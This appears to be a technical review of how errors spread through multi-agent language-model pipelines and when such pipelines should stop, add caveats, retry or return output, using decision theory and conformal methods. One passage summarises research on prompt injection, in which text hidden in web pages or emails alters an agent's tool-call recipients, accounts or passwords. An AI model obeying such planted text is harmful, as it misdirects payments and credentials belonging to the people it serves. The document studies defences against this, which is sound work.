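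In the chains of three agents, the average score improved from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last (lower is better), but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Of the individual claims tracked from one agent to the next, the next agent corrected 35.2%, made 19.4% less wrong, left 21.3% wrong, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In another 3.8%, it spoiled or removed a claim that had been correct. Some of the improvement in the score therefore came from deleting claims.

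The order of the models also explains some of the 0.15 drop. GPT-5.3's average score matches that of the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches that of the third, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA always went third. LLaMA may simply write answers that score better. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with its average of about 0.418 when it went first. Having earlier answers to work from therefore seems to account for a little over half of the drop.

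### The same error at one agent or at all of them

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how an error spreads when the calls form a graph instead of a single chain. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. They ran each question with and without a planted error, and a model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs.

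From these pairs, the researchers estimated how strongly each agent's input reflects changes in the outputs it receives, and how strongly its own output reflects changes in its input. They then combined the estimates to predict the change in the final answer:

*ŷ* = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *Wᴸ*)*MBz*

Here *z* is the size of the planted difference, split into four kinds of error. *B* places it in the inputs of the agents that receive it, and *M* converts input differences into output differences. *W* carries a difference across one handoff and through the next agent, so *W*² covers routes with two handoffs. *L* is the number of handoffs on the longest route, and *C* selects the final answer.

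An error's effects multiply along a route through the pipeline and add up across routes. If three agents in a row each halve an error, an eighth of it reaches the final answer. With four such routes, half of it does. An error can therefore shrink at every step and still affect the final answer substantially.

The predictions ranked the test conditions well. Their average correlation with the measured effects was 0.84, against 0.47 for a regression that ignored the steps in between. They were only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect. The scoring model had also received a description of the planted error, which may have influenced the measurements even though the model was instructed not to treat it as evidence.

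The effect on accuracy doesn't depend on that scoring. When the error was in an input shared by several agents, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it was in one agent's input, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points. The arrangement of the agents also mattered, and a later section compares how much different architectures amplify errors.

*Sherlock* also planted faults, in more than 100 workflows that ran on small models. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Those in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined many inputs were especially vulnerable.

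### Why the studies disagree

Singh and Pawar describe errors as growing when they are passed on, while Jamshidi and colleagues found that they shrink. Much of the difference comes from the information available to the later agents. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, each agent had only the previous agent's text, and the facts were figures from particular filings that a model is unlikely to have memorized. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, the agents had some basis for correcting a mistake, because each one had the question and all the earlier answers, and the models had learned about the topics in training.

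The studies also measured different things. Singh and Pawar tracked specific wrong numbers. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, so deleting a doubtful claim counted as an improvement. Yu and colleagues compared pairs of runs, which shows how much an error changed the outcome but not whether anyone could still detect it.

Even in the financial pipeline, without any checks, the share of planted errors still in the text fell from 96.8% after the Researcher to 60.7% in the final report. So errors tend to become fewer as they pass down a pipeline, but those that remain become harder to detect. Errors are most likely to persist when no later agent has its own access to the facts, and they do the most harm when many agents rely on them.

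### Halting at the first handoff or after a late check

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs start with a wrong figure. The pipeline makes four calls and has one check, after either the first call or the third. If the check flags the figure, the run halts. The table uses both sets of Singh and Pawar's detection rates, because the rates from the pipeline with three checks make the late check look worse than it would be on its own.

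| Detection rates from | Check placed after | Wrong figures caught | Wrong figures missed | Calls spent on the 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with three checks | Call 1 (75.4%) | 151 | 49 | 347 |
| Pipeline with three checks | Call 3 (10.7%) | 21 | 179 | 779 |
| Pipeline without checks | Call 1 (91.9%) | 184 | 16 | 248 |
| Pipeline without checks | Call 3 (65.0%) | 130 | 70 | 670 |

With either set of rates, the early check misses far fewer errors, and the pipeline makes less than half as many calls on runs with a wrong figure. The early check also wastes fewer calls on false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 10% of the 800 sound runs, halting after the first call wastes 80 calls, and halting after the third wastes 240. In both cases, 80 users lose a report that would have been fine.

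Early halting also stops some runs that would have recovered. In the pipeline without checks, about 39% of the planted values did not appear in the final report. If the same share applies to the errors the early check catches, around 59 of the 151 halted runs would have produced a report without the wrong figure, although a conclusion based on it might have remained.

Other researchers have measured this trade-off for systems that abandon a run when it looks likely to fail. In *BAGEN* (2026), a run ended as soon as the model predicted that it couldn't succeed. This saved 28–64% of the tokens (units of text that models process) spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) lets the developer limit the share of successful runs that the system may wrongly abort, then stops as many failing runs as it can within that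 limit. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with classifiers that read the model's internal activity from the first round. These systems predict failure rather than look for a specific contradiction, but a developer could set the same kind of limit for a pipeline that halts when a check flags a contradiction.

### When it makes sense to wait

The table shows the harm from checking late. Acting late is different, because a pipeline can check at the first handoff, record any contradiction it finds, and continue for a while before deciding what to do.

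A pipeline might continue after finding a contradiction because later evidence may settle it. Another worker may be about to open the audited accounts, or a note about a subsidiary's sale may explain why the two revenue figures differ. If the pipeline halts at the first flag, it may ask the analyst a question that it could have answered a few calls later.

Another reason is that much of the work may not depend on the disputed figure. If the revenue report has sections on competitors and the company's management, the agents writing them can continue, because those sections are useful whichever revenue figure is right.

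Sherlock keeps running dependent steps until a check finishes. The expected number of wasted calls is the probability that the check will overturn the output multiplied by the number of calls made in the meantime. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the check is reliable and three calls are made, an average of 0.6 calls are wasted. In Sherlock's tests, this approach shortened the time to a fully verified result by an average of 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. Continuing after a check has flagged an output would waste more calls. With the check from the previous section, 67% of flagged outputs are wrong, so an average of two out of three further dependent calls would be wasted.

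There is also some evidence that agents make poor use of information they find later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agents mentioned the evidence and continued anyway. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error.

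Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their sample excludes any run that recovered because of later evidence. A model annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency. The study therefore can't show how often waiting works, but it suggests that a pipeline shouldn't rely on an agent to notice the answer when it appears.

Waiting is reasonable if the developer can name the step that should supply the missing evidence and make sure the flag reaches it. Until that evidence arrives, the pipeline should hold back every step that would use the disputed figure. In the revenue case, one agent could fetch the audited accounts while another writes about competitors, but none should calculate a margin yet. There is no reason to wait if no later step will consult a new source.

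## Choosing whether to stop, add a caveat or return the output

If a check flags a contradiction that the pipeline can't resolve, the pipeline can return the output as it is, attach a caveat, or stop. (A failed repair or an unanswered question leads back to the same choice.) A developer can program the choice in four steps:

1. Compute the result under each version of the disputed fact. If the result stays the same, return it.
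2. Estimate *q*, the probability that the result is wrong, from the check's record on labelled outputs.
3. Establish whether the recipient can act on a caveat before a wrong result does harm. If not, rule out the caveat.
4. Choose the response with the lowest expected cost at that value of *q*.

The last step requires a number for how much harm each outcome would do. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weighs models' errors by their consequences, argues more generally that nobody can base a decision on a confidence estimate without specifying how bad each outcome would be.

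### Does the conflict change the result?

A conflict is material if the result depends on which side is right. Suppose a bank lends only to companies with a profit margin of at least 10%. With a profit of $5 million, the company's margin is 12.2% on the smaller revenue figure and 10.4% on the larger. It qualifies either way, so the conflict is immaterial to the loan. If the bank required 11%, the conflict would be material, because the company would qualify only on the smaller figure.

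Trying only the two reported revenue figures isn't quite enough, because both workers may be wrong. Calculating the revenue at which the result would change is safer. A $5 million profit is 10% of $50 million, so the company qualifies at any revenue up to $50 million. The contradiction may also come from a wider fault. If one worker opened another company's file, the profit figure may have come from that file too, and the calculation would then be unreliable.

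Whether a conflict is material also depends on who receives the output. The analyst asked for a report that states the company's revenue, so the conflict is material to the analyst even if the bank can ignore it.

For some kinds of data, a developer can skip the calculation and treat every conflict as material. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) sorts the parts of an agent's tool calls by role. Outside text may legitimately shape the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient, a payment account or a password. A conflict over an account number is always material because, unlike two versions of a greeting, two versions of the number can't both be acceptable.

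### Chow's rule

The standard rule for withholding a doubtful answer comes from C. K. Chow, who worked at IBM on machines that recognize printed characters. Such a machine can reject a smudged character and leave it to be rescanned or read by a person. Chow derived the rule in 1957 and analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

The machine works out the probability of each possible identity. It accepts the most probable one if that probability is at least 1 − *t*, and otherwise rejects the character. The threshold *t* comes from the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct answer:

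*t* = (cost of rejection − cost of correct answer) / (cost of error − cost of correct answer)

Suppose a correct output has a loss of 0, a wrong one 100 and stopping 20. Returning the output then has an expected loss of 100*q*, so it is better than stopping when *q* is below *t*, which is 0.2 here. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) stated the rule in this form, as a limit on the probability of error.

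Chow proved that the overall error rate can't exceed *t*, because no accepted answer has a chance of being wrong greater than *t*. The rate is usually well below *t*, because most accepted answers are less likely to be wrong than the limit allows. If a developer can tolerate errors in 5% of returned outputs on average, stopping every output with *q* above 0.05 will stop more of them than necessary.

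The threshold is also the share of additional stops that prevent an error when it is made slightly stricter. At *t* = 0.2, one in five borderline outputs is wrong, so a slightly stricter threshold stops four sound outputs for every error it prevents. At *t* = 0.02, it stops 49 sound outputs per error. Chow observed that "excessive rejection is generally required to reduce residual errors".

All this assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A language model's confidence is a poor substitute for *q*. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open-weight models, now a generation or more old, on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual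 questions. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so a developer doesn't need its exact value. With a threshold of 0.2, the decision is the same whether *q* is 0.04 or 0.12.

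### Adding the caveat

A caveat costs the recipient some time whether or not the output is wrong, and it prevents only part of the harm if the output is wrong. Suppose that reading and following up the caveat costs 5, and that a wrong output with a caveat still does 30 units of damage instead of 100. The three expected costs are then:

- return: 100*q*
- add a caveat: 5 + 30*q*
- stop: 20

Returning the output gives the lowest loss when *q* is below about 0.07, because 100*q* is then less than 5 + 30*q*. Stopping gives the lowest loss when *q* is above 0.5, because 5 + 30*q* is then more than 20. Between those values, adding a caveat gives the lowest loss.

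For the check described earlier, which misses 20% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of sound ones, the cheapest response depends on how many of the pipeline's outputs are sound:

| Situation | *q* | Return | Caveat | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check passed the output, in a pipeline with 80% sound outputs | 0.05 | 5 | 6.5 | 20 | Return |
| The check flagged it, in a pipeline with 95% sound outputs | 0.30 | 30 | 14 | 20 | Caveat |
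| The check flagged it, in a pipeline with 80% sound outputs | 0.67 | 67 | 25 | 20 | Stop |

The same flag from the same check should therefore stop one pipeline and add a caveat to the output of the other. A developer who improves the agents should reconsider how the pipeline responds to a flag, even if the check hasn't changed.

Across 1,000 outputs from the pipeline in which 80% of outputs are sound, the average loss per output is 8.8 if the pipeline stops on every flag and returns the rest, 10 if it adds a caveat to every flagged output, and 20 if it returns everything without caveats. Most of the reduction comes from responding to flags at all, whether by stopping or by adding a caveat.

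The estimate of *q* is uncertain too. The earlier sample of 200 labelled outputs contained 48 flagged ones, of which 32 were wrong. The 95% interval for *q* after a flag runs from about 0.53 to 0.78, which is above the stopping threshold of 0.5. After a pass it runs from about 0.03 to 0.10, which includes the caveat threshold of 0.07, so the sample is too small to show whether passed outputs need a caveat. But a wrong choice near a threshold adds little to the expected loss. At *q* = 0.10, the expected loss is 10 for returning the output and 8 for adding a caveat.

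More generally, let *L* be the loss from returning a wrong output and *S* the loss from stopping. Suppose a caveat adds a loss of *c* for handling it and leaves a loss of *b* when the output is wrong. If the caveat prevents more than a fraction *c* / *S* of the loss from a wrong output, the pipeline should return the output when *q* is below *c* / (*L* − *b*), stop when *q* is above (*S* − *c*) / *b*, and add the caveat in between. In the example that fraction is 5/20, so a caveat that prevents less than a quarter of the loss is never the best choice. A caveat could easily fall short of that if the recipient seldom reads caveats.

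A less specific answer can sometimes replace a caveat. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies systems that replace doubtful details with vaguer statements that are more likely to be true. In the revenue case, the report could say that revenue was more than $40 million, which is true of both figures. That is enough for a reader who needs only the company's rough size, but not for one who has to calculate a margin.

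### When the middle response is a question

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applied the same kind of calculation to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The robot can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The costs depend on whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
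| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Derner chose these numbers to express a preference, not to estimate actual losses. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. The robot should refuse when the probability that the instruction is unsafe exceeds 60%, and ask in between. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction makes the robot ask more often but not refuse more often.

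In CATWAY, the model classifies each instruction ten times and scores it once for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model turns the answers into probabilities, and the cost table determines the response. Derner fitted the statistical model on 432 labelled household instructions, then tested it unchanged on other household instructions and in new settings, including a factory cell and a delivery robot. The tests used three small current models, each with and without a reasoning step.

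On the household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. One of these gave the model the cost table and told it to choose the lowest-cost response. CATWAY's cost was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons on these instructions, but in only about half of the comparisons in the new settings. It was never significantly higher. However, CATWAY had labelled data that the simpler approaches lacked, and Derner chose the range of designs to consider after seeing test results.

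The poor result for the prompt with the cost table fits earlier findings that Derner cites. In one study, telling models the penalty for an error barely changed their willingness to abstain. In another, it changed their willingness in the right direction, but not nearly enough. Applying the costs in code is safer.

A pipeline's middle response might be to pause and ask the analyst. Derner's condition for asking is that the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision after the reply is lower than the cost of the best choice without asking. Suppose a question costs 10, a useful reply lets the pipeline return a correct report, and the pipeline stops if it gets no useful reply. After a flag with *q* = 0.67, asking is better than stopping if the analyst can answer more than half the time. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) treats handing a task to a stronger model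 as a similar decision, which an agent faces repeatedly while it works.

### When the output triggers an action

A caveat reduces harm only if someone can read it and respond in time. Suppose the pipeline's output triggers a payment that nobody can reverse. The payment goes out whether or not the record carries a warning, so a caveat would cost 5 + 100*q*, always more than returning the output without one. That leaves acting and stopping, and Chow's threshold of 0.2 applies. With the check from the example, the pipeline would pay after a pass and stop after a flag. (A later section explains how to enforce the stop.)

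Even when an output is reversible, a caveat in the report's text has no effect if another program reads only the revenue field.

An error in an action often does more harm than an error in a report. If a wrong payment costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.02. Even an output that passed the check is too risky, because its *q* is 0.05. A pipeline with 80% sound outputs could authorize payments only if its check missed no more than about 7% of the wrong outputs, instead of 20%.

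A pipeline can stop a risky action without stopping everything else. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, counts an agent as abstaining if it finishes the safe parts of a task and blocks the risky one, but not if it mentions the risk in a footnote and carries on.

### Coverage and error

Many checks produce a score as well as a pass or a flag, and the developer has to decide how high the score must be for the system to return the output. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss among those answers. If every error counts equally, selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

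In the pipeline with 80% sound outputs, returning everything gives 100% coverage and a 20% error rate. Withholding the outputs the check flags reduces coverage to 76% and the error rate to 5.3%. Withholding 24% of outputs at random would reduce coverage by the same amount but leave the error rate at 20%.

Lowering the score threshold raises coverage and usually the error rate, so one check can produce many combinations of the two. A check with 76% coverage and 5% errors is hard to compare with one that has 50% coverage and 3% errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) avoids this problem by adjusting the threshold until both systems answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates.

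A good score ranks sound outputs above wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that this ranking matters more than whether the scores match how often outputs are actually sound. For example, if 80% of outputs are sound, a checker that gives every output a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which to withhold.

Even a perfect check would have to withhold some outputs to meet a strict target. If a share *μ* of outputs is wrong and the developer wants an error rate of at most *α* among those returned, the system must withhold at least this share:

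(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

The best check returns every sound output and only as many wrong ones as the target allows. With *μ* = 0.20 and *α* = 0.05, it would withhold 15.8% of outputs. Kotte recommends doing this calculation first, before setting any threshold. On one set of factual questions, where the models were wrong 80% of the time, a 10% target would have required withholding at least 78% of the answers. If the minimum share withheld is too high for the product to be useful, the developer needs better agents or a looser target, because changing the threshold won't lower that minimum.

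### What 300 clean outputs show

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold, then has someone check a random sample of 300 returned outputs, and the check finds no errors. This result supports an error rate below about 1% among returned outputs, at 95% confidence. If 1% of returned outputs were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/*n*. Reaching a limit of 5% takes about 60 error-free outputs, and reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000. In a sample of 300, one error raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. The sample contains only returned outputs, so at 76% coverage the developer has to run the pipeline nearly 400 times to get 300 outputs.

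CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe instructions, which by the same calculation supports an execution rate below about 2%. That limit holds only for instructions like those tested, many of which Derner created by writing several versions of the same task.

The developer also has to choose the threshold before looking at the sample, because trying many settings will eventually produce a sample with no errors by luck. If a developer tested 20 settings on separate samples of 300, and each setting had a true error rate of 1%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one sample had no errors. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold picked from data as a separate problem from the accuracy of the confidence scores.

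The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one set of outputs and test it on another. Kotte describes a way to use a single set for both. The procedure tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first one that fails. It then uses the loosest threshold that passed, and the stated confidence level still holds.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods turn labelled past cases into a limit on future errors without assuming anything about the shape of the data. The version most relevant to abstention is conformal risk control. The developer collects *n* labelled cases and loosens the threshold for as long as

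(number of wrong outputs returned + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 300 cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through up to 14 wrong outputs. The added one in the numerator allows for the next case, which might also be wrong. Because of it, the left side is 1/(*n* + 1) even with no errors, so certifying a 1% limit requires at least 99 cases.

The guarantee requires the new case and the past ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from a particular sample may perform somewhat worse.

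The limit in this formula applies to all cases, including those in which the system doesn't answer. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 2% across all questions but 20% across the questions it answers, and the second rate is the one that matters to a user who receives only the answers.

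Sun and colleagues study cascades, in which a cheap model answers if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the question to a stronger one. Only one model's answer counts for each question, so the overall error rate is the sum of each model's errors as a share of all questions. The developer can divide the permitted error rate among the models and see which one exceeds its part. Sun and colleagues use three separate data sets, one to construct the thresholds, one to choose among them and one to certify the result. Their main comparison allowed errors on up to 45% of all questions, which is far too many for most uses.

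When every step contributes to the result, a guarantee for each step doesn't give the same guarantee for the whole pipeline. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) gives the example of three steps, each with a 90% guarantee that its set of candidate answers includes the right one. If the steps fail independently, all three sets include the right answer in only 72.9% of cases. PASC instead records the worst of the three scores for each past case and uses these to set a single threshold. In a test on news text with a 90% target, all three sets included the right answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% when each step had its own threshold. A pipeline that needs a limit on errors in its final output should therefore be calibrated on whole runs.

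An average can hide failures in a rare but dangerous part of the output. Rahman and colleagues studied attacks in which text hidden in a web page or email changes part of an agent's tool call. About 12% of the fields specified a target, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit on violations across all fields would allow violations in about 8% of target fields if every violation occurred there. Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field. However, each kind needs its own labelled cases, and no calibration set had more than 22 fields for credentials such as passwords, far too few to certify a 1% limit.

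### Why a change of agent or task breaks the guarantee

If a developer replaces a model, rewrites a prompt or gives the pipeline a new kind of task, the labelled cases no longer represent what the pipeline will do next. Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The target was an error rate of 10% among returned answers, and the system missed it in 14 of 16 transfers. The underlying models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so even a perfect check would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target.

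An agent can cause this kind of change itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that each step depends on the history of the run, and that earlier decisions affect which situations arise later. For example, if a developer makes an early check stricter, a later check will receive different outputs from the ones used to calibrate it.

One solution is to apply the threshold to the whole run. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) sets its threshold using completed runs, and when a new run crosses it, the system abstains, searches again, uses a safer tool or asks a person. Another precaution is to require the threshold to work on each source of data separately. *Learning What to Skip* (2026), which covers skipping unnecessary steps in multi-agent systems, accepts a threshold only if the upper confidence limit on the harm is low enough for every source. Otherwise, a threshold that fails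 on one kind of task could be overlooked because its average result is good.

The system can also adjust its threshold as it learns which returned answers were wrong. In Kotte's tests, this reduced the share of configurations that missed their target from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. In the 16 transfers to new datasets, it did no better than a fixed threshold.

Kotte proves that feedback on only the returned answers can't guarantee the target when the data may change in any way, unless the system stops answering altogether. A monitor that also received feedback on the withheld answers met the target in all 16 transfers, because it abstained whenever it couldn't establish that answering was safe. A developer should have someone check a sample of the stopped runs as well as the returned outputs. Checking the stopped runs also shows how many were false alarms.

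The available guarantees differ in what they limit and what they need:

| Method | What it limits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Count errors in a fresh sample | Error rate among returned outputs, at a chosen confidence level | A random sample from the unchanged pipeline and a threshold fixed in advance |
| Conformal risk control | Average share of all cases in which the system returns an error | Exchangeable past and new cases |
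| Adjust the threshold during use | Long-run average only | Feedback on returned outputs |
| Monitor with full feedback | Error rate among returned outputs at every point, even if the data change | Feedback on returned and withheld outputs |

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) aims for a limit that holds throughout a deployment while the model continues to learn. The method assumes, among other things, that the risk falls steadily as the score rises.

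A threshold can still work after its guarantee no longer applies. CATWAY executed no unsafe instructions in its new settings, even though it had no guarantee there. But a developer can know whether a threshold still works only by running a new test.

### The case for stopping less often

The best argument against frequent stopping is that it can leave users less protected. Every false alarm withholds a sound report, and in the pipeline with 95% sound outputs, seven flags in ten are false alarms. Users who keep losing good work will learn to override the check or switch it off, and then it won't stop the bad outputs either.

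The loss of useful work can be severe. When Rahman and colleagues limited violations in target fields to 1%, their method stayed within the limit for all six models, but their measure of useful work fell to between 9.4% and 14.9%. In Kotte's tests, simple confidence thresholds achieved low error rates only by withholding 85% to 87% of answers. Derner also tested a version that used only the vote of the ten classifications. In two of the six model setups, this version never executed a clear instruction. It asked a question every time because even ten votes for "clear" left too much probability for the other possibilities.

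The expected-cost rule already takes lost work into account. In the pipeline with 95% sound outputs, it calls for adding a caveat after a flag rather than stopping. Over 1,000 outputs, the average cost per output is 2.9 for adding a caveat after each flag, 3.7 for stopping on every flag and 5 for returning everything. Stopping on every flag in that pipeline is therefore a miscalculation, and the remedy is to keep the check but respond to flags with a caveat.

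The effect of users switching checks off is harder to assess, because the cost of 20 for a stop covers only the run in question. In the pipeline with 80% sound outputs, stopping on flags costs 8.8 per output and using caveats costs 10. If more than about 11% of users switched the check off because of the stops, returning their cost to 20 per output, caveats would be the better policy for users as a whole. None of the experiments above can show how many would do so. In Derner's, for instance, a script answered the robot's questions, so nobody could get tired of answering them.

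Better-targeted checks can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness. *CORA* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether to allow each action by an agent operating a phone. The controller intervened mainly on harmful steps, and agents completed harmless navigation tasks more often with it than without it. This result depends on how well the controller can recognize harm.

The objection is strongest for reports and other outputs that a person will read. With *q* = 0.67, stopping is better than adding a caveat only if the loss from stopping is below 25, so a modest allowance for frustrated users would make the caveat the better choice. For an irreversible action, stopping remains better until that loss reaches 67.

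## When to stop repairing and checking again

After a pipeline repairs a flagged output, it has to check the new version, and the check may flag that too. Many systems retry until an output passes or the budget runs out. This can leave the user worse off, because a repair can introduce errors into a correct output, and each new version is another chance for a wrong output to pass the check.

### What a pass is worth after a retry

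Consider again the pipeline in which 80% of first outputs are sound, with the check that passes 20% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose that a repair fixes a wrong output 30% of the time and spoils a sound one 20% of the time. If the pipeline retries up to three times, its runs end like this:

| When an output passes | Share of runs | Share of these outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
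| First attempt | 76.0% | 5% |
| After one repair | 12.6% | 20% |
| After two repairs | 5.0% | 29% |
| After three repairs | 2.7% | 31% |
| Never | 3.6% | 94% |

The retries raise the pass rate from 76% to 96%. The share of runs that deliver a sound output rises from 72% to 88%, but the share that deliver a wrong one also rises, from 4% to 9%. An output that passes only after three repairs is about six times as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first check. The check works as well as before, but each retry gives it a worse mix of outputs, because most flagged outputs are wrong and most repairs fail.

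Some systems repair every output a fixed number of times, whatever the check finds. Doing this in this pipeline would lower the share of sound outputs from 80% to 70% after one round and 65% after two, and the share would settle at 60% with more rounds.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, traced how this happens in single runs. In one run, a model correctly calculated a charge of $75 from 15 ten-minute intervals, but only four of the check's eight votes passed the answer. The researchers had deliberately given the repairing model an altered problem with 17-minute intervals, so it changed the answer to $40. Six of eight votes passed the new answer, even though the check still had the original problem. In 55% of the 500 problems in this test, a repair turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 24% of those cases, most votes passed the wrong answer.

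### The VRR-Stop rule

Wu and colleagues propose a rule called VRR-Stop, for "verify, repair, repeat". After each check, it estimates whether one more repair is more likely to help or to harm. It uses four rates:

- *A*, the false-acceptance rate of the check
- *R*, its false-rejection rate
- *α*, the probability that a repair turns a wrong output into a sound one (not the error limit for which the previous section used this letter)
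- *β*, the probability that a repair turns a sound output into a wrong one

The rule tracks a belief *b*, the probability that the current output is sound. Before any check, *b* is the share of first outputs that are sound, here called *b*₀. The system then runs the check *m* times on the same output. If *s* of these votes pass it, Bayes' rule gives

*b* = *b*₀(1 − *R*)ˢ*R*ᵐ⁻ˢ / [*b*₀(1 − *R*)ˢ*R*ᵐ⁻ˢ + (1 − *b*₀)*A*ˢ(1 − *A*)ᵐ⁻ˢ]

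With *b*₀ = 0.8, the odds that the output is sound start at 4 to 1. A sound output passes a vote 90% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so each pass multiplies the odds by 4.5. Each flag divides them by 8, because a wrong output is flagged 80% of the time and a sound one 10%. After three passes and one flag, the odds are 4 × 4.5³ / 8, or about 46 to 1, so *b* is 0.98.

Next comes the effect of a repair. If the output is wrong, which has probability 1 − *b*, the repair fixes it with probability *α*. If the output is sound, the repair spoils it with probability *β*. The expected change in the probability that the output is sound is therefore

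gain = (1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*

The gain from another repair is zero at *b* = *α* / (*α* + *β*), which is 0.6 when *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2. Another repair should help if *b* is below this value and harm if it is above.

| Votes that pass, out of four | Belief *b* | Gain from one repair | VRR-Stop's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | +0.28 | Repair |
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.02 | Repair |
| 3 | 0.98 | −0.19 | Return |

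If the system repairs the output, its starting belief in the new version is *b* plus the gain, which it then updates with the votes on that version. If only one of four votes passed the old version, the new one starts at 0.32, compared with 0.8 for a first attempt. Three passes in four would then raise the belief to 0.84, while the same votes would raise it to 0.98 for a first attempt.

The boundary depends only on the repairer, though a better check shows more reliably which side of it an output is on. A repairer that never spoils a correct output has a boundary of 1, so the rule would always repair if repairs used no resources. To account for the resources they use, a developer can require a minimum gain. Requiring a gain of 0.05 lowers the boundary in the example from 0.6 to 0.5, so the pipeline no longer repairs the output with two passes.

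The formula assumes that repeated votes are independent, but often they aren't. If all four votes are passes, it gives a 0.06% chance of an error. But if half of the errors the check misses are ones it would miss every time, the chance is 3.7%.

### Results with small models and a damaging repairer

Wu and colleagues tested the rule with eight votes per round and at most five repairs. They estimated *α* and *β* from up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs from before and after a repair. The table gives the share of correct final answers in four of their tests, all on school mathematics.

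| Model and repair prompt | *J* of the check | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

(VRR-Guard is a fallback for unreliable checks, described below.)

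The main result, in the second row, is that VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 percentage points while making 0.72 repairs per problem on average. But five forced repairs is a very weak alternative. Stopping as soon as most votes passed gave 69.0%, and not repairing at all gave 70.0%. VRR-Stop's advantage over no repair was only 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so the test doesn't establish that the loop helped.

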